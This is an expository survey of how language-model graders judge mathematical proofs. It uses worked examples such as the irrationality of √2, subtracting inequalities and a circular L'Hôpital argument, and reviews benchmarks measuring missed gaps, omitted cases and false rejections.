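On one strict conception, an argument is a proof because a fully formal version of it exists in principle. Alama and Kahle describe that version as a derivation that runs from conventional axioms to the result "in a gap-free way". Almost every prose proof omits steps by this standard, so graders can't use it to decide which omissions matter. *Theorems and Proofs*, a set of computer science course notes from East Carolina University, defines a proof more loosely as a clear argument that "any sufficiently knowledgeable person can check". Under this definition, whether an omission counts as a gap depends on the reader.

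The usual proof that √2 is irrational includes a step that needs justification in some settings but not others. Suppose √2 = p/q, with the fraction in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, hence p is even. Writing p = 2k gives q² = 2k², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption of lowest terms. An olympiad marker would accept "hence p is even" without comment. A teacher who has just introduced even and odd numbers might want the reason, and on an exam question that asks for a proof that p is even whenever p² is even, the assertion alone earns no marks.

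Experts treat the step from "p² is even" to "p is even" as routine because they know it is true, but the proof that √2 is irrational depends on it. With 2 replaced by 4 throughout, the same argument appears to show that √4 is irrational. The step then becomes the claim that p is a multiple of 4 whenever p² is, which is false for p = 2. A grader that accepts the step because it looks familiar would accept both arguments.

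### Subtracting inequalities

Suppose a proof has established that a ≤ b and c ≤ d, and continues: "Inequalities that point the same way combine term by term, so a + c ≤ b + d. Hence, subtracting instead, a − c ≤ b − d." The first sentence is correct, but the second doesn't follow. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5, both starting inequalities hold, yet a − c = 1 is greater than b − d = −3.

Subtraction reverses the second inequality. From c ≤ d it follows that −d ≤ −c, and adding this to a ≤ b gives a − d ≤ b − c, which is the correct result. The faulty version can still be true in a particular case. Rearranging a − c ≤ b − d gives

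d − c ≤ b − a,

so the step holds exactly when a and b are at least as far apart as c and d. In the example above those distances are 1 and 5. With b = 7 in place of 2, the distance from a to b grows to 6 and the conclusion holds, since 1 ≤ 2. A grader that tries a single set of numbers may therefore see the step succeed.

In a long proof, the author may have subtracted where this condition happens to hold, in which case the conclusion is true but unsupported. If the condition fails, the conclusion is false. In both cases, the word "hence" follows a true sentence about addition and suggests that the author has already done the check. One of the grading prompts in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* separates "critical errors" from "justification gaps" and uses this subtraction as an example of a critical error. That label is sensible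 when the author treats the subtraction as a general rule, since no explanation could make the rule valid.

### How such steps get past a grader

Naik and colleagues describe two ways in which graders came to pass flawed proofs. Their two published cases come from IMO-GradingBench, with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the grader. The grader received the benchmark's general prompt, which asks for an analysis and a verdict and counts a solution as correct if it is logically sound and reaches the right answer.

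In one case, the proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the grader repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it without looking further. For the subtraction above, this would mean writing that subtracting the second inequality from the first gives a − c ≤ b − d "as claimed", which looks like a check but only restates the step. The same model caught the error when the researchers gave it a prompt called Logic Chain Verifier, which tells the grader to identify each claim, list the premises it depends on, and check whether it follows from them.

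In the other case, the proof's case analysis was incomplete. The grader invented the missing core justification, attributed it to the author, and passed the proof. The invented argument may even be correct. A capable grader that reads "both factors are even, hence 8 divides the product" can easily supply the remark about consecutive numbers and report that the step is fine. It has then verified the theorem but not the submitted proof. Strict Grader, another of the study's prompts, targets this habit by telling the model to act as a grader who "pretends not to know much math" and adding "Do not fill in gaps yourself."

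When a grader endorses a faulty step, its written analysis repeats the step almost word for word. When it invents reasoning, the analysis contains arguments that the proof does not, so a person can detect the failure by looking for each of the grader's reasons in the submission. Naik and colleagues say that both failures are prevalent across the models they examined, but they give no counts, so it is unclear which is more common.

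In a case from Ospanov and colleagues, a grader defended a high grade by crediting the student with a correction that the proof did not contain. Their grading method, MABGrader, writes justifications for several candidate grades and then chooses among them. The flawed proof defined a graph between people and individual cupcakes and applied Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone in one group can have a separate partner in another. The justification for a grade of 0 held that the theorem was meaningless on a graph set up that way. The justification for a grade of 6 claimed that the student had implicitly corrected the definition midway through the proof. Because the method required a defence of every candidate grade, this case is weak evidence of how often graders do this unprompted.

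Graders can also notice an error but misjudge how serious it is. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* introduced ProofGrader, a grader built on o3. The researchers read 50 solutions on which at least two of its runs had differed from the expert score by two points or more. They found that when a proof rested on a false general claim, ProofGrader often classed the problem as missing justification and gave partial credit, although the false claim invalidated the whole method. In the subtraction example, such a grader would deduct a point or two and ask for more detail about how the inequalities combine, when no such detail exists.

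ProofGrader was not lenient overall. It scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low, so its overall scores did not reveal that it accepted unjustified steps.

### Asking the grader to repair the proof

A grader's ability to fill gaps in a proof can also help it find them. Naik and colleagues obtained the Proof Repair prompt by having Anthropic's Claude Code search for better instructions. The prompt makes the model act as an editor and answer a question about each step: "If this step were wrong, what would need to change to fix it?" The model must fail the proof if it can name specific changes the proof needs, and pass it if every step is valid as written. The prompt lists signs of trouble, such as an inequality that should point the other way, a missing case, a claim that needs an extra condition, or an intermediate result that needs a different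 proof.

For the step about even factors, the model would propose adding that they are consecutive. Under the general prompt, the grader passes the proof because it can complete the step itself, whereas under Proof Repair the need for that addition is the reason to fail the proof. In the published example with an incomplete case analysis, this was enough for gpt-oss-120b to find the flaw it had earlier glossed over.

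The study describes the prompt in two slightly different ways. In the main text, the grader should fail a proof if non-trivial fixes were necessary, but under the printed prompt any concrete change is grounds for failure. The difference matters for routine omissions, such as not mentioning that 8 and 3 have no common factor. Adding that remark is a concrete change, so a grader following the printed prompt literally could fail the proof, while one following the main text would allow the omission. Proof Repair is also of limited use against endorsement, because a grader that accepts the faulty subtraction will find nothing to repair.

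The same search produced twelve error-finding prompts, which together give some evidence that gpt-oss-120b, given a general request for a verdict, often missed flaws it could recognise. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini first described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using the reference solution and marking scheme. With at least one of the twelve prompts, gpt-oss-120b then found the described error in all but three of the proofs, although the paper's introduction puts the number missed at five. The researchers inspected only 15 of the GPT-5 Mini descriptions themselves, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether its own findings matched the descriptions. Several of the prompts were also too harsh to use alone, with false rejection rates of up to 37.3%. The experiment doesn't show that the model can tell real gaps from harmless ones.

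### Human labels for every step

A label on a whole proof can't show whether a grader missed a particular unsupported step, so *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgments of each step. It covers 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent olympiad-level contests, containing 1,860 steps in total. The work took more than 500 hours and involved 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of review.

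The annotators had to fail unfounded logical leaps. When a step cited a theorem, they checked that its conditions held and that the author had described and applied its consequence correctly. They could accept omitted details, as in "the second case follows by a similar argument", but only after verifying that the argument worked.

The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it depended on an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was sound. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout and 158 contained at least one incorrect step. Those 158 solutions had about five incorrect steps each on average, many of them probably consequences of an earlier mistake.

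Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders. Six were process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, and the rest were general language models that judged every step in writing. The table gives results for some of the language models, calculated from the published rates. A flawed proof counts as passed if the grader marked every step correct.

| Grader | Correct steps passed | Faulty steps passed | Flawed proofs passed |
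|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 21.4% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 41.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.0% | 63.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 83.5% |

Weak graders passed almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nine in ten faulty steps and nearly every correct one, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was correct. Miss rates are lower for whole proofs than for steps because a grader needs to object to only one step to fail a proof. The difference is wider because the study also counts steps built on an earlier gap as faulty, and a grader that misses the gap will usually accept those steps too, adding a miss for each one.

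GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed proofs and accepted only 6.3%, but some of its rejections missed the first flaw. The study's averages for how well each model's step labels identified the first faulty step imply that GPT-5 found it in 107 proofs. In the other 41 rejections, its first objection was to a different step from the one the annotators marked. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model from ByteDance, rejected 75 flawed proofs and located the first faulty step in only 32.

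Pandit and colleagues read Seed-OSS-36B's output on several IMO-level problems to see where graders and people disagreed. They found that the model repeatedly accepted partial or under-justified claims. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials. An annotator objected that the "coefficients need not match". For example, 2x and x + 1 are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning the generalisation.

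The other published example is a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that relies on Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples spread out. The annotators wanted the proof to state the exact estimate it used and how it chose n. The solution also left out a case. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step anyway.

These examples fit the high acceptance rates, but they don't show what share of the misses were justification gaps. The 780 faulty steps include calculation errors, false claims and inherited mistakes, and the study does not count them by type. So the 63.5% for Seed-OSS-36B measures its failure to catch faulty steps of all kinds.

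### Proofs with certain labels

Human annotators can disagree about whether a proof step needed more support, but in a simple formal logic a program can settle the question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks in which a program checks the proofs. Most of the tasks use propositional logic, where letters stand for statements that are true or false. The proof language is small enough to explain in a short prompt. One task asks a model to find the first faulty line of a proof and supply a counterexample, so a vague complaint about rigour is not enough.

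One of the study's examples shows what a justification gap looks like when its label is certain. The task is to derive that A and C are both true from four premises:

1. If B and C are both true or both false, then C is true, and either B is true or A is false.
2. If B is true, then A is true.
3. If A is true, then B and C are both true.
4. If A is true, then B is true. Also, either C is false or A is true.

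GPT-5's plan correctly shows that C follows from A. To prove A, it sets up a case argument from the last premise, that either C is false or A is true. When A is true, there is nothing to do. Proving A when C is false is the hard part of the problem, and the plan gives no reason for it. The plan also never mentions the first premise, without which A does not follow. If A, B and C are all false, the other three premises hold and the conclusion fails. The first premise rules out this case because it requires C to be true when B and C are both false.

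The missing step is true because A follows from all four premises. A grader that checked only whether A was true would pass the plan, and one that could use the first premise might silently add it. But the reasons given in the plan do not justify the step. The all-false assignment satisfies those reasons and makes A false, so the gap is a logical error rather than a flaw in presentation.

ProofGrid can also separate errors of form from errors of substance. The researchers ran a strict checker and a tolerant one, which forgave minor surface slips and reported the first substantive error. On the basic proof-writing task, the tolerant checker raised the average accuracy of 24 models by 19 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 62% to 92%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 93% to 99%. The remaining errors included using a statement that was not a premise, a current assumption or something already proved,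 which is close to a formal definition of an unsupported step.

The finding most relevant to graders is what Arkoudas and Batzoglou call epistemic instability. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty inference that they rejected when they saw it on its own. This happened even with top models. Some also changed their notion of correct reasoning, or reversed a verdict, partway through an answer. A model that uses an inference it rejects in isolation has failed to apply its own standard, so a looser standard can't explain the error.

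The evidence is indirect, because it mostly compares models' judgements with the proofs they write, whereas a grader reads proofs by others. The logic also has no mathematical content, so the evidence doesn't show how models treat a citation of Weyl's theorem or a skipped estimate. It does make it plausible that a model can pass a step that it can identify as bad.

### Missed gaps or different standards?

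A sceptic could argue that many "missed gaps" are not mistakes, because the grader detected the omission, judged that a competent reader could fill it, and applied a different standard from the human marker's for how much the author had to write. Some evidence supports this. The two-line omission in the QEDBench algebra proof is an example, and experts grading for IMProofBench often disagreed about whether a proof's logic was wrong. When Naik and colleagues counted proofs with 6 of 7 points as correct on IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy shifted for most models.

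Hard2Verify also gave its human and model graders different instructions. The annotators' guidelines count unfounded leaps as errors. The models' prompt defines a correct step as one that is correct in content and "logically consistent" with earlier steps, and doesn't mention missing support. A true but unsupported statement meets that definition. A model that passed such a step could therefore have been following its instructions, even though the annotators were right to fail it under theirs. The annotators also had official solutions and could use software, including language models.

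These differences can't explain most of the misses by weak graders. All the language models in the table received the same prompt, but GPT-5 passed only 166 of the 780 faulty steps, while Seed-OSS-36B passed 495. So at least 329 of those 495, or two thirds, were steps that GPT-5 rejected, as the annotators did. GPT-5 failed 5.6% of the correct steps, against 3.0% for Seed-OSS-36B. If the main difference between them were that GPT-5 demanded more rigour, it would be expected to fail many more correct steps than that.

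The steps that GPT-5 itself passed are harder to interpret. Some may be gaps it missed, some may be true statements that its prompt allowed, and some may have labels that other experts would dispute. A counterexample such as a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5 shows that a step is false whatever the audience. A reader can also compare the grader's analysis with the proof to see whether the analysis supplies an argument absent from the proof. Whether the author should have included that argument depends on the standard, so a study can settle the question only if people and models receive the same standard.

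A version of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's comparison would help with the remaining cases. A researcher could take a step that a grader passed inside a proof, show it to the same grader with only the facts the author cited, and ask whether the step follows. If the grader now rejects the step, it missed the gap by its own standard. If it accepts the step again, it may be lenient about what an author can leave out, or it may be unable to detect the gap. Asking the grader for the missing argument would help to tell these apart. Neither Naik and colleagues nor Pandit and colleagues ran this comparison.

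## Omitted cases, circular arguments and missing hypotheses

A proof can fail even when every line is true, because the author omitted a case, cited a result that depends on the claim itself, or assumed something the problem does not grant. A grader that checks the lines one by one will find nothing wrong with such a proof.

### Two cases out of three

Suppose the task is to prove that 3 divides n(n + 1)(2n + 1) for every whole number n. A submitted proof runs as follows:

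1. If n is a multiple of 3, then 3 divides the first factor and therefore the product.
2. If n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, then n = 3k + 1 for some whole number k. So 2n + 1 = 6k + 3 = 3(2k + 1), and 3 divides the product.
3. Hence 3 divides n(n + 1)(2n + 1) for every whole number n.

All three lines are true, but the proof leaves out numbers with remainder 2 when divided by 3, such as 2, 5 and 8. This is an *omitted case*, a possibility that the statement covers but the proof does not. One more line would prove this case, because n = 3k + 2 gives n + 1 = 3(k + 1).

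The omission matters even though it is easy to repair. The first two lines never use the factor n + 1, so they would lead equally well to the claim that 3 divides n(2n + 1) for every n, which is false, since n = 2 gives 10. An argument that leads equally well to a false statement is not a proof. Readers can often find an omission by looking for a part of the statement that the result needs but the proof never uses.

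Step-by-step grading rests on an assumption that *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) writes as a formula. A solution with steps s₁ to sₙ is correct if and only if every step is correct:

Correctness = V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ),

where V(sᵢ) is 1 if the author made no error in deriving step i from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. The product has one factor for each written step, so a case that the author left out contributes none. The omission can only show up at line 3, and only if the grader asks the right question there. Line 3 is true, so a grader that asks whether it is true passes the proof. A grader that asks whether it follows from lines 1 and 2 should fail it, since two remainders do not cover every n.

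Some proofs, unlike the remainder proof, contain a phrase that points to the missing case. Gonzalez and colleagues print GPT-5.2 Pro's comments on a solution by Gemini 3.0 Pro that proved an identity for odd values of an index and asserted that the even case "follows similarly". GPT-5.2 Pro objected to the missing even case and gave 0.5 out of 1. It also noticed that a lemma in Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution assumed a quantity was at least 1, although it could be 0. So a strong grader can raise such objections, at least when a phrase or an explicit condition points to the missing case.

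A marking scheme can help by listing the cases in advance. For a problem about a sum that is zero for every even n, one of the schemes from Gonzalez and colleagues gives 0.9 to a proof with a weak justification of the even case and 0.5 to a proof that never distinguishes even from odd. Without a scheme, a grader has to work out the cases from the problem and decide how many marks to deduct for an omission. Two careful graders could disagree about whether the allowance Dekoninck and colleagues make for easy edge cases covers the remainder proof, because the omitted case includes a third of all whole numbers but takes only one line to repair.

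### Circularity and what a proof may assume

In the next example, a student must prove that sin x / x tends to 1 as x tends to 0, with x in radians. The student notes that the numerator and denominator both tend to 0, so by L'Hôpital's rule the limit equals that of the quotient of their derivatives. That quotient is cos x / 1, which tends to 1. Every line is true, and the student has applied the rule correctly.

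The rule needs the derivative of sine, however. The usual derivation in a calculus course starts from

(sin(x + h) − sin x)/h = sin x × (cos h − 1)/h + cos x × (sin h)/h.

The derivation gives cos x only if (sin h)/h tends to 1 as h tends to 0, which is the limit the student set out to prove. The proof is therefore a *circular argument*, one that uses the claim it is supposed to prove, here through a cited result. The student's text doesn't show this, so a grader has to know where the derivative of sine comes from.

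The same text is a valid proof if sine is defined differently. Some courses define sin x as the infinite sum x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, and differentiating that sum term by term gives the cosine without the disputed limit. L'Hôpital's rule is then legitimate, though unnecessary, because dividing the sum by x already shows that the limit is 1. The proof also contains no logical error in a course that has derived the derivative from geometry, but that derivation already proved the limit, so the exercise is pointless. The grader therefore needs to be told what the proof may assume, because that determines whether it is circular.

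Human experts face the same difficulty. One number theory problem in the set from Gonzalez and colleagues, on the distribution of the primes, was meant to be solved without the prime number theorem, which says that there are about x / log x primes up to x. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed the theorem. Their proofs received 0.25 and 0.5, with the same comment that this "makes the question pointless". The comment also said that the problem "strongly suggests" avoiding the theorem, which is weaker than forbidding it. OpenAI's o3-deep-research tried to avoid the theorem but used an equivalent form of it, that the n-th prime is about n log n, and received 0.5. These comments are about the models' proofs, so they don't show whether model graders noticed the circularity.

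A valid step can look circular, as in an algebra proof by o3-deep-research. At the step that Gemini 3.0 Pro left unjustified in the earlier QEDBench example, this proof argued that the map φ leaves every rational number q unchanged because φ(q) = qφ(1) = q. An expert objected that moving q outside φ already assumes φ(q) = q, which would make the step circular. But any map between such number systems that preserves sums also satisfies φ(qx) = qφ(x) for rational q, and with that standard fact the argument is complete. The expert gave the proof 0.5, also noting a smaller problem of wording. Gemini 3.0 Pro and two other author models gave no reason for the step and their proofs received 0.75, so omitting the reason was apparently penalized less than giving one that looked circular.

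Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether graders respond to a change in what a proof may assume. They had the graders mark every proof again with a scheme written for a particular course and an instruction to penalise advanced results used without derivation, such as L'Hôpital's rule in an exercise on the formal definition of a limit. The verdicts changed little. False acceptance rates fell by 2.7 to 4.5 points, to 34.4% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 35.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and 72.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3's false rejection rate rose by 3.8 points to 16.1%.

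Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that graders largely ignore such constraints. This is plausible for Llama 4 Maverick, but the experiment can't establish it. The experts marked only under the permissive scheme, so a grader that correctly failed a proof for using a forbidden theorem would count as wrong whenever the experts had passed it. The rates would also barely change if few of the proofs used advanced results, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

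### Hypotheses added or never used

A *missing hypothesis* is a condition that the proof relies on but the problem does not supply, or one that the result needs but the proof does not account for. One of the graph theory problems asked for the dual of a plane graph, a network drawn without crossing edges. The drawing divides the plane into regions called faces, including the outside region. The dual has one vertex for each face, and each edge of the original gives one edge of the dual, joining the vertices for the faces on either side. If the construction works properly, the dual has as many faces as the original has vertices.

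This holds only when the original graph is connected (in one piece). A single triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 2 faces. Its dual has 2 vertices and 3 edges, so Euler's formula for connected plane graphs (vertices − edges + faces = 2) gives it 3 faces, as required. Two separate triangles have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 faces. Their dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so it has 5 faces instead of 6.

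All five author models gave constructions that never used connectedness, so the experts gave each construction 0.5. The same test revealed the flaw in the remainder proof. A model grader gave one of the five constructions 0.9 and called it mathematically sound, without mentioning connectedness. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute that grade to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although elsewhere they list that model as an author and Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader. The grader also approved the claim that every edge borders exactly two faces. An edge whose removal would disconnect the graph has the same face on both sides, so the claim is false unless the proof counts that face twice.

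In an algorithms problem, the disputed hypothesis was finiteness, as the statement covered all graphs, including infinite ones. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro assumed the graph was finite, and their arguments needed this, one to guarantee that a procedure stops and the other for an induction on the number of edges in a cut. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 invoked Zorn's lemma, a tool for infinite sets, but then used an induction that works only for finite graphs. All three received 0.25.

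These scores are open to challenge. Many textbooks use "graph" to mean a finite graph, especially in work on algorithms, and a reader who follows that convention would see nothing missing. Stating the assumption, as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro did, is also a milder fault than using it without saying so. If a model grader passed one of these proofs, the study would count this as a false acceptance, although the grader might have applied the usual convention.

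### Proofs of false statements

If a statement is false, every proof of it contains an invalid step or an extra assumption. This fault is in the text, unlike the missing part of an incomplete proof, and a grader can also find the problem by testing the statement on small examples. The models that write the proofs seldom give a warning. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model admitted that it could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of these.

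The false algebra statement described earlier also fooled graders other than GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, nearly all the model graders gave 0.9 to proofs that relied on invented algebraic properties. One expert remarked that o3-deep-research had done all the work needed to disprove the statement, failed to notice, and declared it proved.

Another problem asked for a Venn diagram of n sets made from rotated copies of one convex polygon, which is impossible for n ≥ 6. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 claimed to construct the diagram by slightly perturbing regular polygons, and an expert gave the proof 0. Llama 4 Maverick gave it 0.9, and Qwen 2.5 Max gave it 0.9 and 0.75 in two gradings. Grok 4 gave it 0.5 because it never showed that every required region exists.

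Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified a construction of this kind as impossible but still awarded 0.5. It also misquoted the relevant theorem as ruling out every n of 3 or more, which is wrong for n = 3 because three overlapping, nearly circular polygons form an ordinary Venn diagram.

Some graders also marked down answers that correctly disproved the statement in the task. An algorithms problem asked for a proof that a graph has only one minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of edges connecting all its vertices) if and only if it has two given properties. One direction is false. DeepSeek-V3 accepted an author model's counterexample as correct but gave the answer 0.75, below the pass mark, because the task asked for a proof of the equivalence. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9 and explained its deduction the same way.

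Gonzalez and colleagues treat this as a penalty for telling the truth. However, DeepSeek-V3 also praised the answer for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique minimum spanning tree. The expert who marked GPT-5 Pro's answer called that claim wrong and gave the answer 0.25. If DeepSeek-V3 was marking that answer or one like it, its score was too high, even though its stated reason for deducting points was bad.

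If every cycle in a graph has a single heaviest edge, the minimum spanning tree is unique, but the converse is false. In one counterexample, edges of weight 1 join a central vertex to three others, and edges of weight 2 join those three to each other. The three edges of weight 1 form the only minimum spanning tree, but the outer triangle has three equally heavy edges.

### What the published error counts measure

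Some studies that classify mistakes in model-written proofs have separate categories for faults such as omitted cases and circular arguments. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) has more than ten categories. One is "Wrong Division", for a split into cases that overlap or miss a possibility. The paper's example sorts functions into always positive, always zero and always negative, which leaves out functions that change sign. Another, "Circular Reasoning", covers proofs that assume the conclusion or something equivalent to it, whether openly or not. A language model assigned these labels, and people judged only whether whole proofs passed or failed, so its agreement with people supports the verdicts more than the error labels.

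*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) has separate error categories for missing edge cases, inserted assumptions and dropped constraints, and a proof can have several errors. When the models writing the proofs received no outside knowledge, unsupported inferences were the most common error. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) lists "premise smuggling" as one of four failure patterns. The patterns come from mathematicians' comments on failed answers to ten research questions, and the follow-up test used only eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Proof or Bluff?*, the human judges found flawed logic most often, a broad category that includes unjustified steps and wrong reasons.

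The Open Proof Corpus, the largest of these collections, gives no counts by error type, but Dekoninck and colleagues describe some recurring habits, such as reversing an inequality without justification or confusing angles in geometry. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 IMO Shortlist geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems outside geometry and usually where it seemed stuck. Of these habits, generalising from simple examples is the closest to omitting a case. In one proof about acute triangles, Grok 3 Mini considered the equilateral triangle and some triangles with specific coordinates, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and declared the result true for all. Earlier work by Mahdavi and colleagues also found this habit.

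These categories describe the errors made by models that write proofs, not the errors that graders miss. Research on false statements has the same limit. Dekoninck and colleagues mention a dataset that pairs valid and invalid statements with model-written proofs but has no human evaluation of the proofs. BrokenMath, a benchmark cited by Gonzalez and colleagues, shows that leading models write confident proofs of false theorems.

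*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared an automatic checker with GPT-5.4 and had people inspect the 17 solutions on which they disagreed. The checker was wrong on 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that omitted an important reasoning step. Omissions were the checker's main weakness, but the comparison can't reveal flaws that both models missed.

Kong and colleagues sort the flawed proofs that graders passed by type of error. This gives each type's share of the misses, which can differ greatly from the rate at which graders miss that type. Suppose a test set contains 300 proofs with unsupported steps and 20 with omitted cases, and a grader passes 45 of the first type and 15 of the second. Unsupported steps account for 45 of the 60 misses, but the grader missed only 15% of them, compared with 75% of the omitted cases.

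None of the studies described so far reports separate miss rates for omitted cases, circular arguments and missing hypotheses, so it is unknown whether graders find these faults harder to catch than unsupported steps. The cases above make it likely that graders often miss these faults, but Gonzalez and colleagues chose those cases to illustrate failures.

### A test that separates the faults

Ospanov and colleagues have already built part of what such a study needs. They started from correct solutions, matched each part to an item in the marking scheme, and inserted errors worth a chosen number of points. For a mistake in a fundamental part, they also deducted points on the items that depended on it. They report results by grader and method, not by type of error, and their 48 hand-made proofs would be too few to compare types. An even split among four types would leave 12 proofs of each,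 giving a miss rate near 50% a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. To reliably distinguish a miss rate of 40% from one of 60%, a study needs about 95 proofs of each type.

The remainder, sine and graph examples suggest how to plant the faults while leaving most of the text unchanged:

| Fault | Change | Evidence that the grader found it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | Delete the treatment of remainder 2 from a complete proof | It names the missing remainder |
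| Circular argument | Keep the sine proof, but change the definition of sine | It traces the derivative back to the limit |
| Missing hypothesis | Keep a proof for finite graphs, but extend the task to all graphs | It points to the step that needs finiteness |
| False statement | Delete the factor n + 1 from the task | It gives a counterexample such as n = 2 |

Each altered item needs an unaltered partner, because a grader that rejects every proof would otherwise score perfectly. The sine proof is especially useful because its text stays the same while the correct verdict changes. A grader that returns the same verdict both times has ignored what the proof may assume. People should also write some of the faults. In the tests by Ospanov and colleagues, the models agreed slightly better with the intended grades when another model had inserted the errors than when people had.

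A study outside mathematics shows that the design works. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took written explanations of moral judgements about images and introduced a single type of error into each. They asked 800 people to judge whether the reasoning in one explanation contained an error. The participants flagged 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details but only 39.4% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean explanations, so general suspicion probably accounts for some of the omissions they flagged. Vision-language models also had more trouble detecting omissions. Moral explanations have no agreed list of required parts, so the figures don't carry over to proofs, but the gap is a good reason to measure omissions separately.

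### Correct proofs that look incomplete

A grader that looks harder for missing pieces can fail correct proofs, because a later part of a proof can supply what an earlier part seems to lack. For example, a proof that every whole number n greater than 1 has a prime divisor might begin, "Let p be the smallest divisor of n that is greater than 1." It then argues that p is prime, since any smaller divisor of p greater than 1 would also divide n. It explains only in its last sentence that p exists because n divides itself. A grader that applied the formula from *Right Is Not Enough* literally would judge the first step using only the problem and the steps before it. It would find no reason for p to exist, set that step's factor to 0 and fail the proof.

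The same thing could happen to a proof that begins by assuming a graph is finite and later reduces the infinite case to the finite one. Kong and colleagues had their experts read each proof to the end for a related reason. The first local mistake in a model-written proof is often minor, and the error that invalidates the argument may come later.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders on 21 research-level proofs, 10 invalid and 11 valid, in three trials each. The ordinary grading methods it used for comparison accepted invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. The proposed step-level checker found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the valid ones. It did not accept the other three because they relied on unstated conventions, though it accepted one of them after the researchers supplied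 a reference solution and the initial conditions. Three rejections out of eleven is a false rejection rate of 27%, but with so few proofs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%.

The checker in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* wrongly rejected two solutions that reused an argument by analogy because they did not spell out the analogy. It wrongly rejected a third because recovering the intended statement required an additional assumption. These cases involve the same judgements as the even case that "follows similarly" and the finite graph, but here the checker was too strict.

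On one of ProofGrid's proof-checking tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that every model made more false rejections than false acceptances. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, each time for an error that did not exist, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. The counts exaggerate the models' tendency to reject, because the set had only 53 flawed proofs, and a grader equally unreliable on both kinds would make nearly five times as many false rejections as false acceptances. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the flawed proofs, or 53%, and o4-mini accepted 40%. Among the strongest models, only Gemini 3.1 accepted none.

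## Credit for resembling a known or polished solution

A grader may overlook a gap or a missing case because the proof has the lemmas, headings and notation of finished mathematics, or because it follows a solution that the grader knows. A grader can also mark down a valid proof because its method is unfamiliar.

### Three errors on one problem

Suppose the task is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. A well-known argument proves the same for remainder 3. Assume that p₁, …, pᵣ are all the primes with remainder 3, and let N = 4p₁⋯pᵣ − 1. A product of numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1, but N has remainder 3, so some prime factor of N has remainder 3. That factor can't be on the list, because every prime on the list divides N + 1.

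A student copies this outline for remainder 1, with N = 4p₁⋯pᵣ + 1, and claims that N must have a prime factor with remainder 1 because N itself has remainder 1. The claim is false when the list contains only 5, since N = 21 = 3 × 7 and both factors have remainder 3. The copied proof has the same structure as the known one, but its key step is false, so it should fail.

The standard correct proof uses N = (2p₁⋯pᵣ)² + 1, because every odd prime that divides a number of the form x² + 1 has remainder 1 when divided by 4. Another valid proof uses the numbers 2² + 1 = 5, 2⁴ + 1 = 17, 2⁸ + 1 = 257 and so on, doubling the exponent each time, instead of a list of primes. No two of these numbers share a prime factor, and all have the form x² + 1, so taking one prime factor from each gives infinitely many primes with remainder 1.

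A grader could misjudge these proofs in three ways:

| Error | Example | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| *Presentation credit* | The copied proof earns more after someone sets it out in numbered lemmas and formal notation | Two versions of one proof with the same mathematics |
| *Outline credit* | The copied proof earns points because its steps match those of a known solution | One flawed proof, graded with and without a matching solution in view |
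| *Route penalty* | The proof from powers of 2 loses points because it has no list and no contradiction | Two valid proofs of one statement by different methods |

Presentation credit and outline credit are easy to confuse, since a student who copies a textbook solution usually copies its polish too.

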